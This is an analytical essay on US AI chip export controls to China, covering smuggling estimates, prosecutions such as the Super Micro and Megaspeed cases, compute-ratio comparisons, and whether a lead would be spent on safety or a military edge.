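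The diversion estimate, which has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, depends most on a guess about what share of the diverted chips the known cases represent. If 130,000 from those cases really reached China and represent a quarter of the trade, the total is roughly the median. If they represent a tenth, the total is 1.3 million, and if they represent four-fifths, it is only about 160,000.

A single detection rate may also be wrong for a trade in which a few schemes are so large. The Super Micro case accounts for half of the known total, so applying the same rate without knowing about that case would have produced an estimate about half as large. A 25 percent detection rate also implies that undiscovered smugglers have moved three times as much as the known ones. That is easy to believe of brokers who handle a few hundred chips, but less so of schemes that each buy billions of dollars'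 worth of servers.

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell controlled chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer journalists counted them. It generally assumes a vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, but allows for more in the months of 2025 when Washington had stopped sales of the H20. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers bring in without a vendor. Values near the middle of the 2024 ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, give a total of about 146,000 chips, including the added fifth.

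This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two estimates by taking a weighted average of the results from pairs of simulations, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Suppose each method gave 300,000, 600,000 or 1.8 million with equal probability. The median of each would be 600,000, but the median of the nine possible averages would be 1.05 million.

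Averaging also narrows the range, which is fully justified only if the methods make independent errors. These methods are not fully independent, because five cases appear in both sets of evidence. Some servers that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may also be the same ones that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. The true range of uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

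Two earlier estimates are lower:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| ChinaTalk | Total through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
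| Epoch AI | Total through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three groups disagree more about computing power than about the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer models, with B200s and B300s making up about half the chips smuggled in 2025. The groups' broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built its estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. An error in how CNAS counted vendors could therefore affect all three estimates.

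### The Super Micro case

Super Micro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known cases. The evidence against the two companies is very different.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* describes the alleged route. Brokers found customers in China, and a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to that company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China.

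Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), that was 5% of what Super Micro earned over the period. But the indictment specifically describes only about $510 million worth going to China, between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors also say "most of the servers" went there and the Southeast Asian company had no room to store or use so many.

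Epoch AI values the $2.5 billion at about 141,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that between half and all of it reached China. If only the $510 million reached China, the same conversion gives about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The allegation has some support from the Chinese market, where traders first had large numbers of B200 servers in mid-May 2025, when prosecutors say the shipments peaked.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea is strong evidence of the conspiracy, but it doesn't establish how many servers it moved. Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026), and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people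 over exports of AI servers to China, including two from Super Micro and one from Nvidia (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026).

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's estimate includes the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips may be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse or at a site that nobody counted, so Epoch AI lets Megaspeed's contribution fall to zero in some simulations.

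Three governments have looked into Megaspeed, and none has publicly established that its chips went to China. The Department of Justice (2026) confirmed on 17 November, in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, that it was leading a criminal investigation, but announced no charges. Commerce had opened its own inquiry in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

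Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences related to false declarations about servers (The Straits Times, *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*). They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and they are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. In Malaysia, where the chips were supposed to be, the prime minister said there was no evidence they had left the country, though his trade ministry was still checking (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

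The most direct claim comes from unnamed sources. ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed legally rented computing in Malaysia to the Chinese company Alibaba, and that some of the servers later went to a technology company in Shanghai. If so, Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies through both legal rental and smuggling, and some of the smuggled servers had first been rented out legally. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips, which could settle the matter. If the firm finds all 50,000, the total for Epoch AI's list of known cases falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

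The smaller cases vary just as much:

| Case | H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | One guilty plea; co-founder denies the charges |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Under investigation; no American charges announced |
| Aperia | 10,000 | Company charged in Singapore |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | Charged with fraud in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal indicates that the chips reached China |
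| Florida property company | 126 | Prosecutors say 400 A100s reached China |

Hao Global's plea deal covers less than 1 percent of the computing in the list. Even a conviction in Singapore might not show that chips went to China. Prosecutors there accuse Li Ming of lying to an American supplier about who would use the servers. They say he sent the servers to Malaysia and then to a third destination they have not identified. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its courts will consider whether someone committed fraud.

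### A failure, or a shortage with a large hole in it

By the standard of leak-proof denial, the controls failed even if the low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents is right. Those chips would be enough for several of the largest training runs of 2025 if one developer could collect them in one place.

If the controls are meant to impose cost and delay, the number of smuggled chips matters a great deal, and at first sight it looks bad for the controls. The median estimate is that smuggling increased China's stock of computing power by 55 percent. If that stock doubles every year and smuggled chips remain the same share of it, China reaches any given level of computing power about seven and a half months earlier than it would without smuggling. The low estimate gives a little under four months and the high estimate nearly fifteen. The buyers didn't pay very much for this time, because all of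 the smuggling came before prices rose in 2026.

China was still short of AI chips at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled ones. It had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, between 8 and 9 percent of the world total implied by Epoch AI's figures.

Failed attempts also count under this standard, although Epoch AI rightly leaves them out of its total. Gerut describes three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using false papers that named buyers in Thailand. A company's compliance checks stopped the deal, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. Investigators in the Florida case stopped a shipment of 50 H200s and another of ten supercomputers. Each failure delayed a buyer in China, though it doesn't help a critic determine whether any route stays open.

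No comparable estimate covers 2026, so it is unclear how much smuggling continued that year. Epoch AI expected the disruption of several large operations to reduce it, and the scarcity traders reported late in the year suggests that it did.

### Three times, ten times or thirty

Published comparisons of American and Chinese computing differ by a factor of ten. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It gives the difference as 9.5 million, but those figures differ by 9.7 million. The error probably comes from a second total for China, 4.8 million, which appears above a breakdown that adds up to only 4.59 million. With either total, the ratio is about three to one.

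That ratio understates the American advantage because it counts weak and strong chips equally. More than half of China's accelerators were chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls, and the rest were Huawei's. Epoch AI calculates that the H20s China bought up to April 2025, worth almost $18 billion, were equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s.

CSIS also leaves out smuggled chips. If we add Epoch AI's figure of 466,000, smuggled chips make up less than a tenth of China's accelerators but provide about a third of its computing power. The comparison is rough because the two sources use different methods, but it shows why smugglers' customers pay extra. Smuggled chips are far more powerful than most of those a Chinese company could buy legally.

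Heim's ratio of ten to one is also uncertain. A chart in his RAND commentary shows the United States with 77 percent of capacity and China with 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. If China's share were instead the 8 to 9 percent that Epoch AI's figures imply, and America's were still 77 percent, the ratio would be about nine to one.

The highest figure also comes from CSIS, which estimates that five American developers had about 30 times as much computing power at the end of 2024 as China planned for a national network by 2025. This comparison is misleading. It counts an H100 as performing four quadrillion operations a second, about four times its speed at the precision common in training. If China's target is measured at that precision, the ratio drops to about seven. The network is also only part of China's computing power.

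A ratio of six to ten therefore seems most plausible for the chips inside each country in 2025. Rented chips narrowed the effective gap. In a November 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

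### How far behind the models are

The US lead over China in computing power, at six to one or more, has not produced a similar lead in the best models. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) found no significant difference between the two countries' best models on standard benchmarks in July 2025. It cites a Stanford University chart that shows Chinese developers as, at worst, fast followers.

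The gap is larger on harder tests. In the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese model got only about 60 percent as far through a simulated network attack as the leading American models did. A network attack takes a long series of dependent steps, whereas many benchmarks consist of short questions. Developers can also prepare for a public benchmark more easily than for a government's own test. A model may therefore match its rivals on a leaderboard but be well behind them on a long, difficult task.

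To convert the difference in steps into a lag in months, we would need to know when an American model first completed as many steps as Kimi K3, and count from that date to Kimi K3's release. The answer would depend on the test and on which models companies release. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but a Chinese company may have a better model that it hasn't released, as American companies sometimes do.

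### Why the lag is not the delay

Measuring how long the controls have delayed Chinese developers would require comparing their models with the ones they would have built by the same date without the controls, which nobody can observe. The lag between Chinese and American models is a different measure. If Chinese developers are nine months behind, the controls may have caused no delay, because the developers might have been nine months behind anyway. The controls may also have caused more than nine months of delay, if Chinese developers would otherwise have been ahead.

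AI Frontiers rightly judges the controls on chipmaking machines by how large China's chip industry would have become if it could have bought the machines. For AI models, however, it mainly compares Chinese benchmark scores with American ones, and concludes that the controls "have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". The scores alone can't support that conclusion, because they show that Chinese developers kept up but not how fast they would have moved with more chips.

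Followers can also keep up with far less computing power than leaders need. A leader has to try many methods that fail, while a follower can read about the ones that worked. The follower can also distil the leader's model and benefit from general improvements in algorithms.

A simple model shows how large this last effect can be. Let R be the ratio of the leader's computing to the follower's for a single training run. Let g be the factor by which the computing needed for a given capability falls each year, and k the factor by which each side's computing grows each year. After T years, the follower's own computing has grown k<sup>T</sup> times, and each unit of it achieves g<sup>T</sup> times as much. It reaches the leader's original level when these gains make up for the ratio, so

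T = ln R / (ln g + ln k)

Suppose that computing doubles every year on both sides, that the ratio is ten to one with controls, and that it would have been three to one without them. Barnett's range for g, from 3 to 60, gives very different results:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Lag with controls | Lag without controls | Delay caused by controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 months | 7 months | 8 months |
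| 10 times | 9 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 60 times | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |

In each row, the controls more than triple the leader's advantage in computing but add only a few months to the follower's lag. An observer would see only the total lag, not how much of it the controls caused. The model also assumes that every improvement in algorithms reaches both sides at once, which favors the follower. If American developers kept their methods secret, the same chip shortage would produce a longer lag, while distillation would shorten it. The length of the lag is therefore poor evidence of whether chips matter or the controls are working.

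R is also the ratio for a single run, and a follower can reduce it by putting most of its chips into one project. CSIS argues that this is what matters, since China needs only one developer with enough chips to match the Americans. It thought China could probably already build clusters of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American ones at the time, and could perhaps keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

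### One good model, or a whole industry

Concentrating chips in this way takes them from everyone else, which is central to Heim's argument that a shortage limits a whole industry more than any one training run. In the RAND commentary, he compares AI systems to employees, whose number depends on how many chips an economy has to run them. On his figures, the United States could employ about ten times as many as China, in fields from drug discovery to AI research. A country with more chips can also try more research ideas at once and spread its fixed costs over more customers. If he is right, most of the damage from the controls does not show up in comparisons of the best models.

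Chinese developers have complained about this shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". AI Frontiers also cites Wang Qi, an executive at Tencent's cloud business, who suggested in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow AI adoption by limiting inference or making it more expensive.

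These men have an interest in what they say. A founder who blames the chip shortage has an excuse if his models fall behind, and an argument for more help from the state. But Liang's complaint also gives Washington a reason to keep the controls, so he had some cause to say nothing. DeepSeek's actions are better evidence. After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, it restricted access to the service that lets other companies' software use its models, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. It had built a model that people wanted but could not serve all of them, as Heim's argument predicts.

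The strongest evidence on the other side comes from press reports, cited by AI Frontiers, that as many as 80 percent of the AI chips in China may have been unused. If developers could have rented those chips, the shortage was largely due to poor organisation, and more imports would have helped little.

But idle chips may not be useful to AI developers. State-owned telecoms companies built many of the data centres and often ran them badly, and many medium-sized sites were too unreliable to serve AI models at scale. A developer that needs ten thousand matching chips in one place gains little from a few hundred in each of several provinces. AI Frontiers suggests, on what it admits is weak evidence, that the controls may have caused some of the waste by signalling that chips were strategically important and so encouraging state companies to buy hardware they had no use for.

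Whether the shortage will eventually hold back the best Chinese models depends partly on how developers use computing. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, more than China could assemble from smuggled, weakened and domestic ones. AI Frontiers points to a shift from larger training runs towards models that do more of their computing while they answer. If that shift continues, Chinese developers could keep building models close to the frontier but struggle to serve more than a fraction of the people who want to use them.

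## Buying a lead, and what the time is for

If a shortage of chips keeps Chinese developers some months behind, the United States gains from it only if somebody puts those months to use. The argument for lead-buying, which means using controls to gain or lengthen a lead so that the time can be spent on something, has four premises:

1. Controls delay the rival.
2. The delay lengthens the lead of the country that imposes them.
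3. That country can spend the lead on something valuable.
4. The value is greater than the cost of the controls.

The evidence on smuggling and computing suggests that the controls cause some delay, though nobody can say how long. Whether the delay becomes a lead depends on the field. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, lists a dozen areas in which a country might lead, including cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and the ability to fit AI into institutions, and points out that different countries may lead in different ones. A shortage of training chips could lengthen the American lead in the best models while China moved ahead in using slightly weaker models in its factories.

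### Lead time in the Cold War

The United States and its allies restricted the Soviet bloc's access to technology for four decades, coordinating their control lists through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris. In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the restrictions in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, usually called the Bucy report after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The task force judged controls by how much lead time they preserved.

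The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, and concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered much more than finished products. A buyer who gets a complete factory and trained staff, rather than a single machine, can make more machines and improve them. The task force wanted the United States to refuse technology that would be revolutionary for the country receiving it, but thought officials could approve technology that would be only an evolutionary step. Refusing a step that a country is about to take on its own gains very little time.

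By this reasoning, chipmaking machines and skilled engineers deserve more protection than chips. The analogy isn't exact, because developers use AI chips to make something else. AI chips are closer to factory equipment than to a finished product, as Heim's comparison with production lines suggests.

A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Lew Allen, a retired Air Force general, returned to the question in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). It accepted that controls should keep important military technology from the Soviet bloc, or at least delay its arrival, because NATO relied on better weapons to offset larger Soviet forces. The panel found that the Soviet Union obtained Western technology through espionage, diversion and legal purchases, and that export controls could do little about the espionage. It estimated that the controls directly cost the American economy $9.3 billion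 in 1985, and recommended that Washington restrict fewer goods and agree with its allies on which ones.

Neither panel required controls to be leak-proof. But the Soviet Union's lag in computing, like China's today, is a poor measure of what the controls achieved, because central planning would have held back Soviet industry anyway. A lead was also easier to use then. NATO knew what it wanted the lead for, and weapons stayed in service for decades, so a design advantage of a few years lasted a long time.

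### What a lead could buy

Military and economic advantage is the oldest reason for wanting a lead in AI. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper about the state of AI in 2028 that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a September essay that Bauschard quotes, warning that if projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party took the lead, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

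Bauschard replies that turning a high benchmark score into drones still requires people to source the minerals, run the factories, train the engineers and organise the military units. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models that are a year or two behind and trying to win by putting them into robots, weapons and factories faster than America does. If he is right, an American lead in models has little military value until the armed forces and industry use them.

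Other people want a lead so that developers can slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for people to learn much about dangerous ones by studying them. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used it to improve alignment, the work of making models act as people intend. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would also use the time for testing, more careful operations, and research into what happens inside models.

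Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggested another use for the time in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The essay describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a few leading developers can build a model with a dangerous ability and when many people can. Toner doubts that governments can keep such abilities scarce for long, because the cost of reaching a given level falls quickly. She wants them to use the buffer to make society more resilient. Against biological weapons, that could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks sooner.

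The length of the buffer depends on how fast the computing needed to train a model falls. Suppose that developers first need 10,000 chips to train a model with some dangerous ability, and that many groups can do it once 100 chips are enough. If the computing needed falls by a factor of g each year, the buffer lasts ln 100 / ln g years. Over Barnett's range for g, that is a little over four years for g = 3, two years for g = 10, and just over 13 months for g = 60.

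Publishing a model's weights ends the buffer at once. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open models, so for many abilities the buffer may be no longer than those companies' lag behind the leading developers. Chip controls that delayed them by three months would then give hospitals and software makers roughly three more months to prepare. But Toner is concerned about misuse by anyone, and an American company could also end the buffer by publishing weights.

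A lead might also help the United States bargain. Amodei hopes that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both governments more room to negotiate limits, according to The Indian Express. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later add a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. He presumably thinks a rival has little reason to accept limits if it expects to catch up, but might prefer limits on both sides if it expects to fall further behind. But a rival that expects to fall further behind might also refuse, because an agreement would make its inferior position permanent.

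In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This would rule out relaxing the controls in return for Chinese restraint, though they could still strengthen Washington's position in talks.

Some of these uses compete. A developer that holds back for six months while its rival keeps developing loses six months of its lead, so the United States cannot use those months for safety and also keep them as a military advantage. Preparing defences conflicts less with keeping the lead, because a developer can keep working while hospitals and software companies get ready.

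### Do developers spend a lead on safety?

Anthropic once promised to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

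This condition is defensible because if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the dangerous model still appears, and the careful developer has less influence over how people use it. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, so the condition requires the least restraint when the race is tightest, which may also be when developers are least careful.

The policy also concerns a company's lead over its competitors, whereas export controls affect a country's lead over China. Suppose three American developers are within a month of each other and all eight months ahead of China. Any one that slows down alone for two months falls behind the other two, even though the country still has its eight-month lead. Tighter chip controls could extend the American lead to a year without giving any of the three more room to pause.

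In his September essay, Amodei addresses this problem by proposing that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledges that some of this would be legally difficult. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that the companies would need an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei also proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, a step Anthropic has adopted on its own, and coordinating with authoritarian governments.

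In the essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, according to Bauschard and to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). To protect that lead, he wants Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, and prevent theft and unauthorised distillation of models. He believes these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

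These numbers are hard to reconcile. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, but most estimates put the American lead at well under a year. The lead would have to grow before developers could use that much of it, and he expects that growth to happen over three to five years. Yet he also worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. Developers would have to deal with that danger using the lead American companies already have.

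The government that imposes the controls also wants to use the lead to win the AI race, rather than to slow down at home. President Trump said in September that he wanted to keep the United States ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. He called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy as having an offensive half, which helps American companies pursue human-level AI, and a defensive half, which slows China.

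AI companies have encouraged this way of thinking. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the industry has used the story of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Anthropic, unlike much of the industry, asks for more regulation, but it too has argued for export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

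The best evidence that a developer will spend a lead comes from Anthropic, and it is weak. Amodei writes in his second essay that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to follow its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that it sometimes doesn't. He also objects that the company is racing to build superintelligence so that it can set an example of building it safely, which pushes others to race as well. Even if Anthropic has given up some of its commercial lead, export controls may not be what made that possible.

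### Does a slower leader lose its lead?

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges this by comparing Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save effort. They distill American models, adopt proven methods, and can wait for training data to become cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely.

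The estimate relies on work by IFP, which found that the top American developers had about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting chips rented abroad. Based on past trends, that should put the American developers about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation lets the Chinese developers close about half of that gap.

This also suggests how much of the lead Americans would lose by giving up computing. If capability rises by the same amount each time computing doubles, and a ratio of 16 to 1 is worth 13 months, the lead before any copying is

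L = 13 × log R / log 16

where R is the ratio of American to Chinese computing and L is in months. Every halving of R costs three and a quarter months. American developers could give up half their computing and still have a lead of nearly ten months, or three-quarters of it and have six and a half. The follower would then have less to copy, too, because the leader would be producing new methods more slowly.

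ChinaTalk also considers American companies holding back finished models for longer. If copying is worth six months to Chinese developers, and American companies delay each release by six months, the Chinese developers lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The gap may hardly change. But the delay doesn't slow progress inside the American companies, so it doesn't reduce the risk of an accident during training.

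ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead. If so, a given lead would last longer than Amodei assumes. But the conclusion depends heavily on the figure for distillation, for which ChinaTalk describes the evidence as scarce. The conclusion also applies more to slowing down than to stopping. If American developers stopped altogether, followers could still copy everything already released, and one seven months behind might need only about seven months to catch up.

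### How long a lead lasts

One way to measure progress in AI is by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a research group that tests models, measures length by how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length had recently been doubling roughly every four months, compared with about every seven months over the longer period from 2019 to 2025.

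If the length doubles every d months, a developer with a lead of L months can complete tasks 2<sup>L/d</sup> times as long as its rival can:

| Lead | Advantage in task length if it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |
| 4 years | 4,096 times | 116 times |

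A four-month lead is thus one doubling. When the leader's best model can complete 16-hour tasks, the rival's can complete 8-hour tasks. Four months later, the rival reaches 16 hours and the leader reaches 32. The lead lasts as long as both keep the same pace, but the leader has any particular ability to itself for only four months.

How much one doubling matters depends on which tasks it brings within reach. If breaking into a power company unaided is a 12-hour task, the leader can do it and the rival can't, so four months is a serious military advantage, but if it's a four-hour task, both can do it. Task length also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each side can run. Heim's argument implies that the side with more chips could still run more copies even after the rival's best model caught up.

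The calculation also assumes that both sides progress at the same constant rate. Amodei thinks AI is beginning to build its own successors, which could make the leader progress faster than the rival. Suppose the leader's doubling time falls to two months while the rival's stays at four. After a year, the leader's task length has grown 64 times and the rival's eight times, so a two-to-one advantage has become 16 to one. At its own pace, the rival would need another 16 months to reach the level the leader had at the end of that year. A four-month lead at the right moment could therefore become a lasting one, provided the rival couldn't copy the faster methods.

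Faster progress can make a four-month lead more valuable against a rival, but it doesn't give people more time to prepare. A hospital that needs six months to replace vulnerable software needs six months however fast models improve. Faster progress also means that hospitals and safety researchers face stronger models by the end of the lead.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI do not last because the technology spreads quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. He is arguing against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should drop safety rules to stay ahead. He reasons that it is foolish to give up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within months.

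Abiri's figures match those in Stanford University's AI Index for Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. Like other leaderboards, Chatbot Arena can hide a large gap on long, difficult tasks, and a two percent difference on its scale can't be converted into months. But his broader point fits ChinaTalk's estimate of the lag, which is also in months.

Supporters of controls can answer that a lead only has to cover the years that matter most, so controls may succeed even if they stop working in 2032. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a January essay in which Amodei said that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the "critical period" for building very powerful AI was likely to fall within those years.

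But the argument depends on knowing when the critical period is. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises Anthropic for assuming that transformative AI will arrive in two years and that only what happens before then will decide the competition. It points out that Amodei published a version of the same argument in January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which claimed that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the controls even more important. If the critical period comes ten years later than expected, a government that used its leverage early will have slowed its rival at the wrong time.

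### Do controls feed the race?

Opponents also argue that controls make the race worse and an agreement harder to reach. Beijing presented Amodei's essay that way. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, KPBS reports. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Sputnik, sees a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the gap with it.

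A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express, models a race between two players. In the case closest to Amodei's description, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to take advantage. The newspaper reports that, in the model, greater fear of a catastrophe ends the laggard's sprint, but cutting its supply of chips does not.

A much simpler calculation gives chip controls some role but also shows how they might backfire. Suppose the laggard values winning at 100 and losing control of AI at minus 200. If it thinks a sprint has a one-in-five chance of ending in that loss, the expected damage is 40, and it will sprint if it sees more than a 40 percent chance of winning. Controls that cut its chance of winning from 50 percent to 30 percent should make it stop. But if the controls also convince it that leading in AI is decisive, it may come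 to value winning at 200. It will then sprint at any chance above 20 percent, so cutting its chance to 30 percent won't stop it. A laggard that valued losing control at minus 1,100 would stay out of the race in either case, which supports the preprint's emphasis on fear of catastrophe.

The laggard could also respond outside the race. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, *Foreign Policy* magazine's research arm, warning that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. China could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it was too late.

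It is harder to show that controls have prevented an agreement. The two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, after almost four years of chip controls and less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. But a hotline doesn't require either side to give up any capability, so it is weak evidence that they could agree on limits while the controls remain.

Limits would also need verification. The New Indian Express compares a speed limit on self-improving AI with the SALT treaties, which capped missiles that satellites could count. From the outside, though, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one that is answering users' questions. Chip controls may make verification harder by pushing chips into the black market, where a later agreement would have to find them. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no records for inspectors to follow,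 and that states expecting a ban might stockpile hardware.

Yet verification is also a reason to control chips early. Governments can more easily keep Barnett's option of a halt open while a few large data centres hold most of the computing power. Amodei made a similar point in June, when he listed export controls among policies that "preserve optionality" but said they were not enough. Controls that leave fewer chips in China make a future inspector's job easier, as long as not too many of those chips are hidden.

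### One or two years, or four or five

Scott Alexander's comparison suggests that the size of the lead matters more than whether there is one. He estimates that ten times as much computing gives the United States a lead of one to two years. By his account, China hopes that smuggling chips and stealing technology will keep the gap at that "manageable" level instead of a "disastrous" four to five years. Depending on enforcement, the same controls could therefore produce a lead that China could manage or one large enough to change the contest.

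By Alexander's conversion, a lead of four to five years would be hard to reach by controlling chips alone. If ten times as much computing gives a two-year lead, a four-year lead requires 100 times as much and a five-year lead more than 300 times. If it gives only one year, they require 10,000 and 100,000 times. Alexander cites an IFP projection that America would add 31 times as much computing as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, which converts to a lead of about one and a half to three years. The rest would have to come from stopping China from copying American methods, by protecting secrets and preventing distillation.

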